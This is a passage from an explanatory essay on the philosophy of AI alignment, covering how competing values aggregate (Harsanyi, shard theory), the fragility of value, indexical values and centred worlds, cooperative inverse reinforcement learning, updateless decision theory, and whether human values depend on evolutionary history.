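Even if the argument works for two people, one person may be unable to enforce such a deal between his own competing values. John and David can sign a contract, but when a man books the gym on Sunday and promises himself he will go on Tuesday, nothing enforces the promise. People sometimes pay in advance or arrange to meet a friend there to make themselves go, which suggests that their values don't merge by themselves.

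### When several values add up to one

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem about when several utility functions must combine into a weighted sum. He was thinking of the members of a society. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, applies the theorem to the competing interests of one person as well. It has three conditions:

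- Each part's preferences satisfy the four axioms of expected utility theory.
- The person's overall preferences satisfy them too.
- Whenever every part is indifferent between two options, so is the person.

If all three hold, the person's overall utility is

V = c + w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + …,

where V₁, V₂ and so on are the utilities of the parts, c is a constant, and the weights w₁, w₂ and so on are the same in every situation.

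To see why the parts have to be added, suppose Nadia cares about friendship and work. She can have a score of 5 on each for certain, or toss a coin to decide which gets 10 and which gets 0. Each part has an expected score of 5 either way, so neither gives her a reason to prefer one option. If she multiplied the scores, the certain option would be worth 5 × 5 = 25 and the coin toss would be worth 0 however it landed. She would then strongly prefer the certain option, which breaks the third condition. If she adds the scores, both options are worth 10.

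The theorem doesn't determine the weights, which can be negative. Pitis chose this version of the third condition so that a group's overall preferences could oppose those of a sociopath. Similarly, the student who dislikes her own selfishness might give it a negative weight. To guarantee positive weights, we need a stronger condition, such as requiring that the person prefer an option whenever all her parts do.

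The third condition doesn't have to hold exactly. Nascimento (2025), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, considers someone who sometimes goes slightly against her parts. When all of them like X at least as much as Y, her overall score for X can be lower than her score for Y, but by at most 1 point. Nascimento proves that if she still maximises expected utility, her overall score is always within half a point of some weighted sum. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) notes that the theorem can fail if there are infinitely many outcomes and the third condition covers only some of the lotteries over them.

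The second condition is a bigger problem because people don't satisfy the axioms. Tom doesn't meet it, since his weights change when he hears music. Even if each part of a person is perfectly consistent, their values might still fail to combine into one utility function, for two reasons.

One is that the parts may differ in how patient they are. In an example from Pitis, someone chooses each day between work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5, and the part of her that enjoys it halves the value for every day she has to wait. A day of work is worth 0.3, and the part that cares about work multiplies by only 0.9 for each day of delay. Added together, her plans are worth:

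| Plan | Total value |
|---|---|
| Play for ever | 1.00 |
| Work for ever | 3.00 |
| Play today, then work for ever | 0.5 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.20 |

So she plays today and intends to start work tomorrow. But tomorrow she faces the same choice with the same numbers, so she plays again. If she keeps doing this, she ends up with the worst of the three plans.

Pitis proves that this problem is general. If the parts can discount the future at different rates, no overall preference can meet Harsanyi's conditions, give every part some weight, and keep favouring the same plans as time passes. The solution is to let the overall preference depend on the past, so that another day of play is worth less to someone who has already had one. The result may matter for real brains, because different dopamine neurons seem to discount future rewards at different rates.

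The other reason is that the parts may have different beliefs. Udell thinks that some shards share a single model of the world, while others may rely on their own way of recognising things. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) shows that when beliefs differ, a fixed weighted sum is not always the best way to serve everyone. Suppose two sisters are about to share a cake. Ana is 90% sure it is lemon, and Bea is 90% sure it is chocolate. Both would prefer to give the whole cake to Ana if it is lemon and to Bea if it is chocolate, rather than cut it in half, because each then expects to get 0.9 of a cake instead of 0.5. Fixed weights would not favour either sister based on the flavour, so carrying out the agreement requires giving more weight to whichever sister made the better prediction.

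Udell concludes that shards are the form a utility function takes in a brain too small to hold a ranking of all possible worlds, rather than an alternative to a utility function. If the conflicts between a person's shards were resolved perfectly, she would roughly maximise a combination of the outcomes they push her towards. That is plausible as an ideal, but it means that an AI examining her brain today would find the separate shards and not the combination. There could be several combinations, depending on which shards took priority over which.

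### Evidence for competing values

The idea that possible actions compete for control has good support in biology. In the lamprey, a jawless fish, different regions of the pallium (the part of the brain that corresponds to our cortex) handle different behaviours, such as tracking prey or fleeing from a predator. Each region sends a signal to the striatum, and the more valuable its behaviour would be at that moment, the stronger the signal. The basal ganglia, which include the striatum, block all these behaviours by default and release the one with the strongest signal.

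A reader of Pope and Turner's essay noticed how closely this resembles their bidding shards. The resemblance supports only part of their theory, because shards are supposed to be learned from rewards and a lamprey doesn't have to learn to flee that way. The lamprey example also isn't evidence for Taylor's second option over her first, because if all the signals use the same scale, a single maximiser would choose the strongest one too.

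One critic complained that most of what is true in shard theory was already known, mainly from research on how the brain makes predictions and from older models of the mind as a group of agents. He thought the new parts were mostly confused, and that the new vocabulary made it harder for alignment researchers to find the existing work. The overlap with earlier work is not evidence against the theory. If researchers in several fields arrived independently at the idea of competing parts, we have more reason to believe it.

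A comparison of shard theory with psychology and neuroscience raises the more serious problem that people's values may be less tied to context than the theory suggests. The comparison's author accepts that people learn many desires in particular contexts, much as Pavlov's dogs learned to salivate at the sound of a metronome. But the brain also has networks that direct attention from the top down, according to a person's plans. Someone who instinctively reaches for a juice box may stop because she remembers that it belongs to a colleague. She may also connect experiences from different parts of her life and apply one principle to all of them.

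People also acquire many of their long-term aims by imitation and from what others tell them, without first being rewarded. A teenager may decide to become a doctor after reading a novel. A shard theorist could answer that admiring a character is itself rewarding, or that the teenager's earlier shards favoured the plan. Either may be true, but if every way of acquiring a value counts as reinforcement, the theory no longer rules anything out. Udell admits that shard theory also doesn't explain how adults get better at working out which of their past actions were mistakes, sometimes years later and without any new punishment.

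Computer simulations suggest a reason why brains might have separate values. In 2023 Zack Dulberg and colleagues simulated agents that had to keep several bodily needs satisfied by finding different resources. Some agents learned with a single system that handled all the needs together, while others had a separate learner for each need. The agents with separate learners explored more and coped better when the environment changed. This shows that separate values can be useful, although these agents still combined their learners' estimates into one score to choose each action.

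In 2023, Turner and his colleagues reported the most direct test of shard theory so far, using a small neural network that solves mazes. Another team had trained the network on mazes in which a piece of cheese was always near the top right corner. When the cheese was somewhere else, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Turner and his colleagues found that its choice depended on context, such as how close the cheese was. They also found eleven channels in the network that tracked the cheese's position, and by changing the activity in these channels, they could partly control where the network went.

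So a network trained on one task can acquire two goals and switch between them, as shard theory predicts. But this network was small, and its two goals have an obvious explanation, since reaching the cheese in training always meant going to the corner. The result is weak evidence about whether human values work the same way.

Later in 2023, Turner and others steered language models by a similar method. For example, they took the difference between a model's internal activity for "love" and for "hate" and added it to the model's activity as it wrote, which changed the tone of the text. In 2024 Alex Cloud, Turner and colleagues trained a small agent so that different parts of its network controlled different behaviours. These experiments show that engineers can influence or separate behaviours inside a network, but not that competing values usually form there on their own.

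A contributor to the discussion *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* calls the theory incomplete rather than wrong, and suspects that using it has so far caused more mistakes than progress. He had expected that a shard capable of planning would eventually take control of the others. He notes that this is one of Chan's nine theses, so it may not be an objection to the theory. But if it happens, an agent that starts with many values may end up with few.

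### What is lost if an AI omits one value?

In his 2009 essay "Value is Fragile", Yudkowsky argued that a future shaped by almost all of our values could still be almost worthless. He compared it to dialling a phone number, where getting nine of the ten digits right doesn't connect you to someone who is 90% like your friend. His main example is boredom. An AI that had every human value except the dislike of repetition might work out the best possible experience and then replay it forever.

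Taylor doubts that boredom is a basic value and rejects the fragility thesis as Yudkowsky states it. She thinks human values probably overlap. A trained neural network still performs well after it loses a few neurons, because others do similar work. Similarly, an AI that had never learned about boredom might still provide variety if it had learned about curiosity, humour and friendship.

The harm from leaving a value out of an AI's objective depends on how values combine. Suppose that people care about friendship, knowledge and variety, and that an AI has 12 units of resources to divide among them. Each value's score is the square root of the units it gets, so the first unit does more good than the tenth. People would want each value to get 4 units. An AI whose objective omits variety gives 6 units to friendship, 6 to knowledge and none to variety.

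| | 4, 4 and 4 units | 6, 6 and 0 units | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores added | 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 | 2.45 + 2.45 + 0 = 4.9 | 18% |
| Scores multiplied | 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 | 2.45 × 2.45 × 0 = 0 | 100% |

With ten values instead of three, the loss falls to about 5% if we add the scores but stays at 100% if we multiply them. Yudkowsky's phone number analogy matches multiplication, because a single wrong digit means the call doesn't reach him.

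Harsanyi's theorem seems to favour addition, but Yudkowsky could reply that a friendship consisting of one conversation repeated for ever isn't worth much, however good the conversation. This is a good point, and it also supports Taylor. If friendship requires variety, an AI that has learned what people value in friendship has learned to provide some variety. It would produce the endless conversation only if it misunderstood friendship as well as omitting boredom.

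Adding values together offers much less protection when the omitted value can fall far below zero. The AI in the table only neglects variety, but an AI that had learned every human value except the avoidance of pain would accept any amount of pain for the slightest gain in another value. It would carry out a plan that raised the friendship score by 0.1 and lowered the pain-avoidance score by 1,000, and people would lose far more than 100% of what they had hoped for. Overlap between values may help here too, since severe pain makes it harder to be a good friend, but it wouldn't protect anyone whose suffering didn't affect the AI's other aims.

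The comparison with damaged neural networks also has limits. A network that has lost some neurons may still recognise ordinary photographs, which resemble the ones it learned from. A powerful maximiser searches for the best world by its own standard, and that world may be unlike any in which our values have overlapped. For example, people who enjoy one another's company also get variety, because nobody can repeat a perfect evening exactly, but an AI might be able to.

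Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, has questioned the fragility thesis on other grounds. People differ somewhat in their values, probably even after long reflection, yet few of us think that a future shaped by another person's values would be worthless. So some range of values around our own must lead to acceptable futures, but we don't know how wide that range is or how far outside it an AI's values would fall. Grace also points out that faces are complicated and one without a nose would be horrible, yet programs that learn to generate faces from photographs don't leave out noses.

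The faces are good evidence that a machine can learn something complicated without anyone listing its parts, but weaker evidence about what happens when a machine maximises what it has learned. A program that generates faces is built to produce typical ones. If we searched for the image that a face-recognition program scores highest, we might get a strange pattern that no person would call a face. Grace's comparison is therefore more reassuring for an AI that tries to produce good outcomes of a familiar kind than for one that looks for the best outcome imaginable.

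Udell hopes that even a partly aligned AI would preserve a great deal of value. If training gives an AI some human values along with many alien ones, he expects the human ones to bargain on our behalf as the AI becomes more intelligent. Even a small fraction of the resources within reach of an advanced civilisation would be enormous.

But a value with a small weight in an AI's utility function may not get even a small share of the AI's resources. Suppose human values have a weight of 1% and alien values 99%, and the AI divides its resources to maximise the weighted sum. If each side's score rises in proportion to the resources it gets, the AI gives everything to the alien values, because each unit adds 99 times as much to the sum when spent on them. If the scores are square roots, as in the table, the human values get about one part in 9,800. If the scores are logarithms, which rise by the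 same amount each time the resources double, the human values get 1%. And if the shards that plan furthest ahead take control, as in Chan's thesis, the human shards may be lost before any bargaining happens.

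## What are indexical values, and can an AI pursue someone else's?

An AI could learn all of a person's values and still be useless to her if it got wrong whom they were about. If it copied a hungry woman's wish for food word for word, for example, it would want food for itself. Taylor calls such values indexical, a term from the philosophy of language. The philosopher John Perry (1997) explains in *Indexicals and Demonstratives* that "I" and "you" are indexicals because they refer to different people when different people use them. What "here" and "now" refer to similarly depends on where and when someone says them.

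### The shopper with the torn sack

Perry once followed a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. The trail got thicker each time Perry went round the counter. Finally he realised the torn sack was in his own trolley, and he stopped to straighten it.

In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, Perry (1979) describes following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realised that he was that shopper and stopped. He asks what he came to believe at that moment, since he had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. "John Perry is making a mess" explains why he stopped only if he also believed "I am John Perry", which brings back the word "I". Even a longer description has this problem. Learning that the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway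 west of the Mississippi was spilling sugar would have stopped him only if he knew that he was that philosopher. "Now" works in the same way. A professor who knows that a meeting starts at noon may sit in his office at noon until he realises that it starts now.

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, in their 2013 book *The Inessential Indexical*, called the topic an illusion. They see nothing special about "I", because people often fail to notice that two descriptions fit the same thing. Someone may trust the Lord High Auditor and distrust the Paymaster-General without knowing that one man holds both offices. *Some comments on Revisiting the Essential Indexical* calls Perry's answer to them devastating, and Perry (2022), in *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, maintains that there are essential indexicals in the sense he originally meant. The best reason to agree with Perry is a case described by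 the philosopher David Lewis, in which nobody has overlooked a fact of that kind.

### Worlds with a marked person

Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, imagines two gods who know exactly which possible world they live in, and so know every fact about it. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna. The other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is. If one of them found out, he would know more, but he wouldn't have learned anything new about what the world is like.

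The same is true of what they want. Suppose both gods think their world is very good and want no other, but neither cares which god he is. If one of them then starts to want to be the god on the tallest mountain, he has a new desire, although he still doesn't want the world to be any different.

Lewis develops an idea from the philosopher W. V. Quine, who considered a cat that wants to escape from a dog by getting onto a roof. Suppose a world contains two very similar cats, one safe on a roof and the other in a dog's jaws. Whether our cat would like that world depends on which cat it would be. Quine suggested marking a point in the world, and Lewis thinks it may be better to mark one of its inhabitants. A world with a marked inhabitant is called a centred world. Marking each cat in turn gives two centred worlds, one that the cat wants and one that it fears.

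We have to mark a time as well. Lewis describes looking forward to the evening when he has finished graduate admissions and can think "Thank goodness that's over!" The dates of the work are the same before and after that evening. He is pleased because they have now all passed.

We can therefore write an indexical value as V(w, i, t), which measures how good a world w is from the standpoint of a person i at a time t. For hunger, a crude version would be

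V(w, i, t) = amount of food in i's stomach in w at t.

The wish that nobody anywhere should starve fits the same form, but its score doesn't depend on which person or time we put in.

Lewis points out that decision theory hardly has to change if people assign probabilities and utilities to centred worlds instead of worlds. In an example he borrows from Perry, Rudolf Lingens is an amnesiac lost in a library. Lingens works out that there are two such amnesiacs, one at Stanford and one in Harvard's Widener Library, and that he is one of them. The way out is down at Stanford and up at Widener. If he is 70% sure that he is at Stanford, going down gives him a 70% chance of getting out. If both men go down, one escapes and the other doesn't. Both outcomes happen in the same world, so a utility function over whole worlds can't represent Lingens's preference for being the man who escapes.

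Indexical values resemble what moral philosophers call agent-relative reasons, which refer back to the person who has them. But an agent-relative reason concerns what someone ought to do, whereas an indexical value is a fact about what they want. For example, many people think a father has a special reason to feed his own children. A father who doesn't care about his children may have that reason without the value. Alice wants food in her own stomach even if morality gives her hunger no more weight than anyone else's. Taylor's definition of human values is about wants, so it works whichever moral theory is right.

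### Three ways to adopt Alice's wish

In Taylor's example, Alice wants plenty of good food in her stomach, and Bob has no natural wish for food to be in Alice's stomach. If Bob wants to satisfy her value, he has to give her the sandwich, whereas satisfying his own means eating it. An AI could adopt Alice's wish in three ways:

- It could copy the wish and want food for itself.
- It could fix the wish to Alice and want food in Alice's stomach.
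- It could track Alice's perspective and want whatever she wants.

| | AI copies the wish | AI fixes it to Alice | AI tracks Alice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice is hungry | Takes the food | Feeds her | Feeds her |
| Alice is full | Takes the food | Keeps feeding her | Stops |
| Alice decides to fast | Takes the food | Feeds her anyway | Lets her fast |

Copying a person's indexical values into an AI is clearly a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) that a robot could learn from people's behaviour in the morning that they want coffee, but "we don't want the robot to want coffee". An AI that copied Alice's appetite exactly would compete with her for food.

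Tracking looks best in the table, but it is ambiguous when Alice's tastes can change. Suppose the AI can either make Alice pasta, which she would rate at 6 out of 10, or give her porridge and a drug that makes her adore it, so that she would then rate it at 10. Today she would rate a life of drugged porridge at 1. If the AI goes by what Alice will want afterwards, it gives her the drug, because 10 is higher than 6. If it goes by what she wants today, it makes pasta, because 6 is higher than 1. But an AI that always went by the tastes she has today would keep making pasta after she stopped liking it. We want the AI to follow the changes that Alice goes through by herself and ignore the ones it causes by manipulating her, so we again need a way to tell manipulation from honest influence.

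Taylor expects the translation to become harder the more a goal depends on the details of someone's mind, and she gives aesthetics as an example. An AI can check whether Alice has eaten without knowing much about her. But if she wants a beautiful garden, "roses in Alice's garden" is a poor substitute, because she may find too many roses vulgar. The AI has to predict whether she would find a garden beautiful before planting it. And if she wants to make something beautiful herself, the AI will fail by doing the gardening for her, even if the result is lovely.

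If someone can copy Alice, the goal "food in Alice's stomach" no longer specifies whom the AI should feed. Suppose a machine scans her while she sleeps, and in the morning two people wake up with her memories, but there is only enough breakfast for one. According to *Notes on “Can you control the past”*, two identical copies in identical rooms are both you until they start to see different things, but even if that is right, it doesn't settle which of them the AI should feed.

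Gradual change causes a similar problem. *Persons in Prospect* explains the philosopher Derek Parfit's view that what matters in survival is a combination of two relations, psychological connectedness and psychological continuity. Two people at different times are connected if they have direct psychological links, such as one remembering what the other did. They are continuous if a chain of connected people joins them. Suppose that Alice keeps 90% of her memories and aims each year. After 20 years she has 0.9²⁰ ≈ 12% of the original ones. The chain is unbroken, so an AI that goes by continuity still serves her fully, but one that goes by connectedness now gives her little weight.

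Parfit later gave extra weight to connections involving a person's distinctive features, or features she values in herself. That seems sensible, but it means the AI would need to know some of Alice's values before it could decide who counts as Alice.

### A theory of relativity for meanings

Taylor thinks an AI would need a general method for translating goals from one mind to another, which she calls a "semantic theory of relativity" by analogy with physics. A cup on a table in a moving train is at rest for a passenger, but moves at 30 metres per second for someone on the platform. Both descriptions are correct, and we can convert either into the other if we know the train's speed. Taylor wants a similar conversion for meanings, so that an AI could start with what Alice wants in Alice's terms and work out what to aim for in its own.

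Centred worlds provide part of such a theory. To convert Alice's "food in my stomach", we put Alice in place of i. But this assumes that she and the AI describe the world w in the same terms. Suppose Alice wants her ice cream to contain only natural vanilla flavouring. The main flavour molecule, vanillin, is the same whether it comes from a vanilla pod or a factory, so an AI that describes the world in terms of molecules may have no concept that matches "natural". It has to work out whether she cares about the taste, the other substances in the pod or the farmers who grew it, or whether her wish depends on a mistake about chemistry.

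For more on how meaning depends on perspective, Taylor refers readers to the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith's *On the Origin of Objects* (1996) and *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Smith argues that people and other creatures divide the world into objects as they deal with it, each from their own position and for their own purposes, rather than finding it already divided. If he is right, Alice's perspective affects what she means by "food" and "stomach" as well as "my", so replacing that one word won't be enough. Taylor acknowledges that nobody has worked out the theory she wants in any detail.

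Waiters satisfy their customers' indexical values without such a theory because they and their customers have similar bodies and concepts. Taylor accepts that training an AI on human data could bring its concepts closer to ours. The lack of a theory therefore seems less serious for serving breakfast than for situations where human concepts give no clear answer, such as when Alice has been copied.

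Taylor also suggests avoiding much of the translation by making people themselves more capable, for example by genetic enhancement or by running detailed simulations of their brains. An enhanced Alice would pursue her own goals from her own point of view, so nobody would have to translate them.

### Understanding Alice and caring about her

An obvious objection is that any highly capable AI would understand other people's perspectives. To negotiate with Alice or sell her anything, it would have to know that she means her own stomach when she says "my stomach".

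Taylor replied to this objection that the difficulty is specifying the AI's goal. Some part of the AI may know exactly what Alice wants without the AI caring about it. A con man understands his victims' wishes very well and uses that knowledge to take their money. Taylor added that the situation would be different if the AI's builders knew how to write indexical goals into it.

Her reply is correct, but researchers have at least a mathematical description of a goal defined in terms of someone else's. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define a game between a human and a robot, which they call cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Only the human knows her reward function, but the robot's payoff is exactly her reward. In the notation above, the robot's utility is V(w, Alice, t) from the start, although it has yet to learn what V is.

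For example, suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that Alice wants coffee and a 40% chance that she wants tea. The right drink has a value of 10 to her and the wrong one 0, and the annoyance of being asked subtracts 1. If the robot makes coffee without asking, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. If it asks first, the expected value is 10 − 1 = 9, so it asks. It has no interest in coffee for its own sake, and if it learned that she wanted tea, it would have no reason to resist the change of plan.

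The game also changes how Alice should behave. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour, treats the robot as a passive observer and assumes that the human acts as if she were alone. But making coffee as fast as possible is a poor way to teach someone to make it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that Alice explain the steps and show the robot where the spare coffee is, while the robot might ask what an unfamiliar button does and try making a cup under supervision.

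*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) applies the idea to a human, Alice, and a robot who prepare a meal together. Alice has an incentive to let the robot work out which recipe she has in mind, and the robot can start helping before it is certain. Suppose soup and salad both need tomatoes but only soup needs onions. If Alice wants soup and is cooking alone, she can start with either ingredient. If the robot is helping, she should start with the onions so that it can infer she is making soup.

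So the fact that values are indexical doesn't prevent an AI from pursuing someone else's. But the game leaves out several problems that Taylor considers difficult. It assumes that the robot's payoff is Alice's reward, whereas developers would have to train or program a real AI to make this true. Alice knows her own reward function, which real people often don't. The two players describe outcomes in the same terms, and there is only one Alice, who does not change. The robot also faces the difficulty of telling her values apart from her mistakes.

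### When a copy changes its mind

Even if an AI tracked Alice's perspective perfectly, her indexical values could require it to take conflicting actions. Wei Dai lists this among decision theory's unsolved problems in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023). He writes that indexical values are not reflectively consistent, which means that an agent with such values would want to change its way of making decisions after examining it.

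Suppose a machine will copy Alice tonight, and two people, A and B, will wake up in her place. A will choose between keeping $10 and giving B $15, and B will have no choice to make. Alice cares about money only if she gets it. Before the copying, she thinks she is equally likely to wake up as A or as B.

| | A keeps $10 | A gives B $15 |
|---|---|---|
| Alice, before the copying | ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5 | ½ × 0 + ½ × 15 = 7.5 |
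| A, after waking up | 10 | 0 |
| B, after waking up | 0 | 15 |

Beforehand, Alice wants A to give the money away. When she wakes up and learns that she is A, she wants to keep it.

People who change their plans after learning something have usually discovered that the world isn't as they thought. But Alice knew all along that there would be an A and a B and what each choice would give them. When she finds out that she is A, she learns nothing new about the world, yet she reverses her ranking of the two outcomes.

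If Alice could modify herself before the copying, she would make herself care equally about A's money and B's. A would then give B the $15, because $15 is more than $10, which raises Alice's expected value tonight from $5 to $7.50. She would pay up to $2.50 for the change. Her selfish values therefore give her a reason to get rid of them, but she no longer has that reason once she has woken up as A with those values unchanged.

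In an earlier essay, *Where do selfish values come from?*, Dai considers three ways to build a selfish agent. The first agent cares only about what it perceives, such as its own pleasure. The second starts by caring about everyone and, with each observation, stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation, so it would stop caring about B as soon as it saw the letter A on its door. Both designs are reflectively inconsistent. The third agent has a fixed utility function that contains a detailed description of the individual it favours. That would be consistent, but people aren't born with descriptions of themselves in their brains.

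A commenter answered that a brain doesn't need a description of itself, because it can point to itself. A computer may store a number that means "the data at this position on my disk". The number contains no description of the data, and on another computer it would point to something else. This explains well how a newborn baby can be selfish without knowing anything about herself. But the inconsistency remains, because if we copy the whole computer, each machine's number points to its own disk, just as A and B each care about themselves.

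Dai helped to start updateless decision theory (UDT), a line of work that avoids the problem. An updateless agent chooses the best overall policy for all the situations it might find itself in. *Another attempt to explain UDT* puts the idea as "You're all your copies at once." The agent then follows that policy instead of working out what would be best given what it has just learned.

In the copying example, the agent compares the policy "if I am A, keep the $10" with "if I am A, give B the $15". Its utility function scores whole worlds without marking anyone as "me", so it can't favour whichever copy it turns out to be. If it counts the two copies' money equally, the policies score 10 and 15, so A gives the money to B. The agent can still favour a particular copy, as long as the weights never change. With a weight of 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B, keeping the money scores 9 and giving it scores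 1.5, so the agent wants A to keep the money both before and after the copying.

In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2017) similarly finds that the right decision in these puzzles depends on whether the copies are selfish or altruistic towards each other. UDT is therefore consistent partly because it excludes the values that cause inconsistency. Dai acknowledges this and asks what humans should do, since we seem to have such values.

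One response is that unselfish values have the same problem. Suppose a stranger who can predict your behaviour tosses a coin. If it lands tails, he asks you for $100. If it lands heads, he gives you $10,000, but only if he predicts that you would have paid after tails. Before the toss, being someone who pays is worth ½ × 10,000 − ½ × 100 = $4,950. After tails, paying just loses $100. This is equally true if all the money belongs to a charity and you care only about the charity, so updating on new information can cause inconsistency without any selfishness. But someone devoted to the charity can fix the problem by adopting UDT and keep her values, while Alice has to give hers up.

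Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, compares the disagreement between copies to that between a person's present and future selves, such as when someone plans to wait for a larger reward and then takes the smaller one. She thinks it is always rational to commit in advance to caring about your copies, and irrational not to. She expects rational agents to resolve such conflicts by negotiating with themselves.

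This works if Alice thinks about it tonight and can bind herself. It is less helpful to A tomorrow morning, when she has the $10 in her hand, B has nothing to offer her, and no earlier promise binds her. An appeal to consistency shows that she would have done well to commit herself, but not that she should now act as if she had.

In *Against dynamic consistency*, DiGiovanni doubts that rationality requires people to be consistent over time at all. He draws on the philosopher Brian Hedden's time-slice rationality, on which a person at different times is no more a single decision-maker than two different people are. On this view, Alice and A want different things, and neither has made a mistake. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* takes a position in between, treating keeping to the earlier plan as a way of cooperating with your past self, which is a separate consideration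 from making the best decision now.

Whoever is right, the AI still has to choose whom to obey if Alice tells it tonight to make sure that A hands over the $15, and A tells it in the morning to leave her alone. Tracking "Alice's perspective" doesn't settle that choice. Nobody can copy people yet, so the example matters mostly as a test of the theory. But the time in V(w, i, t) changes for everyone, and a person's wish for her pain to end *now* can conflict in the same way with what she wanted for herself yesterday.

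### Selfish people with identical values

Indexical values also make it harder to speak of "human values" in the singular. Suppose Alice and Bob are equally hungry and there is one meal. If Alice eats it, she scores 10 and Bob scores 0. If Bob eats it, the scores are reversed. If they share it, each scores 7.

Alice and Bob have the same values in the sense that the same function, V(w, i, t), describes both of them, and they would swap preferences if they swapped places. But they disagree about outcomes, since each one's favourite is the other's least favourite. Taylor's measure of alignment needs a score for each world, and V gives one only once we specify a person. An AI aligned with Alice gives her the meal, which scores 10 out of 10 by her values and 0 by Bob's.

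Taylor relies on people being similar to each other. This similarity helps with values such as wanting less suffering in the world, but not with selfish ones, because identical twins with identical tastes each want the same slice of cake for themselves.

How much this matters depends partly on what people want for themselves. Alice can eat only so much, so an AI with enormous resources could feed both her and Bob with almost no sacrifice by either. Everyone can stay alive at once, though the desire to do so is also indexical, so selfish people can all agree that an AI should not kill everyone. But Alice and Bob can't both be the most admired person in town, however much wealth there is.

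We could try to remove the conflict by asking what people would want if they didn't know who they were. Dai notes that someone might think it was a mistake to let her values change with her observations, and want to undo the changes. If she went back to before her first observation, she would no longer be selfish. Alice and Bob would then each have an equal chance of being either person, and would give an expected score of 7 to sharing the meal and 5 to letting one of them eat it all. Harsanyi used a similar thought experiment to argue for maximising people's average utility. But Alice does know who she is, and by Taylor's definition her values are what she wants now. An AI that shared out the meal on these grounds would be applying a principle of fairness that she might not accept.

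Altruism reduces the conflict more directly. Suppose that Alice gives her own welfare a weight of 1 and that of each of the 1,000 other people in her town a weight of 0.01. If each person either flourishes or doesn't, she gives a score of 1 to a world in which only she flourishes, 10 to one in which everybody else does, and 11 to one in which everybody does. If the others weigh welfare the same way, they all rank these worlds in nearly the same order, although any two of them would still compete for something only one could have. Real people's concern for strangers may not add up like this, since few of us care a thousand times as much about a thousand deaths as about one. The less it adds up, the more an AI that serves "human values" has to favour some people over others.

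## Do human values depend on evolutionary history?

Evolution produced the human brain, so in a trivial sense everything we want depends on evolution. Taylor's argument relies on the stronger claim that creatures as intelligent as us but with different ancestors would have wanted different things.

Many values depend only partly on evolution. Our distant ancestors never ate ice cream, so natural selection can't have favoured a liking for it. People learn to like it by eating it, but only because they already enjoy sugar and fat. Cats can't learn to like sweetness because they have no working receptor for it.

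### Modules, general learners and culture

In *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015), Jake Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, contrasts two hypotheses about the brain. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, two founders of evolutionary psychology, popularised the first, evolved modularity. They describe the mind as a collection of specialised programs that evolved to solve particular problems, such as recognising faces, choosing mates and watching for predators. On this view, learning mostly fills in the details. Cannell favours the second hypothesis, the universal learning machine, which Taylor sets aside. It holds that genes supply a learning algorithm, a reward system, a rough layout and a few simple circuits, and that the brain learns the rest.

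Some of his main evidence comes from experiments on ferrets. In 2000 Jitendra Sharma and colleagues reported that they had redirected the nerves from newborn ferrets' eyes to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing. As the ferrets grew up, this area developed cells that responded to lines at particular angles, much as cells in the visual cortex do. In a companion study, ferrets learned to go to one spout for a reward when they heard a sound and to another when they saw a light. They chose the "light" spout even when the light reached only the rewired side of the brain.

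Cannell thinks such results rule out innate modules in the cortex. A critic answered that the rewired area processes vision less well than a normal visual cortex, and that specialised areas lie in much the same places in everyone's brain. Cannell thinks this may be simply because the nerves from the eyes and ears arrive there. Either way, the experiment is about perception. The rewiring changed which part of the brain the ferrets used to see, but they still came to the spouts because they wanted the reward.

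Cannell also argues that the genome is too small to specify much of an adult brain. It has about 3 billion base pairs, which can store 2 bits each, while the brain has about 100 trillion synapses (connections between neurons), or roughly 17,000 for every bit. But a short program can have a long output, as a few lines of code can print a million digits of π. Values may not need much space either. A thousand innate drives, at 10,000 bits each, would take up less than 0.2% of the genome.

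The universal learning machine conflicts less with Taylor's assumption than she suggests. Cannell's learner starts with a learning algorithm, some initial expectations about the world, and a utility function. It can learn from experience how to achieve its goals, but it needs some goals to start with, and in humans evolution supplied these. So someone can believe that the brain learns nearly everything it knows and still expect a different evolutionary history to have led to different values.

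Neither hypothesis deals much with culture. Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* points out that each generation of humans passes on part of what it has learned, whereas most of what other animals learn dies with them. Values can therefore build up over centuries without any change in our genes. Sarma and Hay's *Mammalian Value Systems* (2016) divides human values into values we share with other mammals, the effects of human thought, and the effects of several thousand years of social and cultural history.

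Yudkowsky and Soares give the end of slavery as an example in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think the Christian belief that God made all people, and that all are equal in his eyes, played an important part in ending it. That belief may have spread partly because it obliged Christians to send out missionaries. They would like to think that people would have come to oppose slavery without the belief, but they doubt that history supports this, and we can't tell because history happened only once. They add that another species would have reacted differently to the same events, so culture's influence doesn't make biology irrelevant.

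### Could genes make us afraid of death?

Turner argues in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022) that genes can't build a circuit that detects thoughts about death and responds with fear. If natural selection favoured people who feared death, such a circuit would be the simplest way to produce the fear. But children have to learn what death is, and the neurons that store the concept probably differ from one person to the next, so genes can't specify in advance which neurons should trigger the fear.

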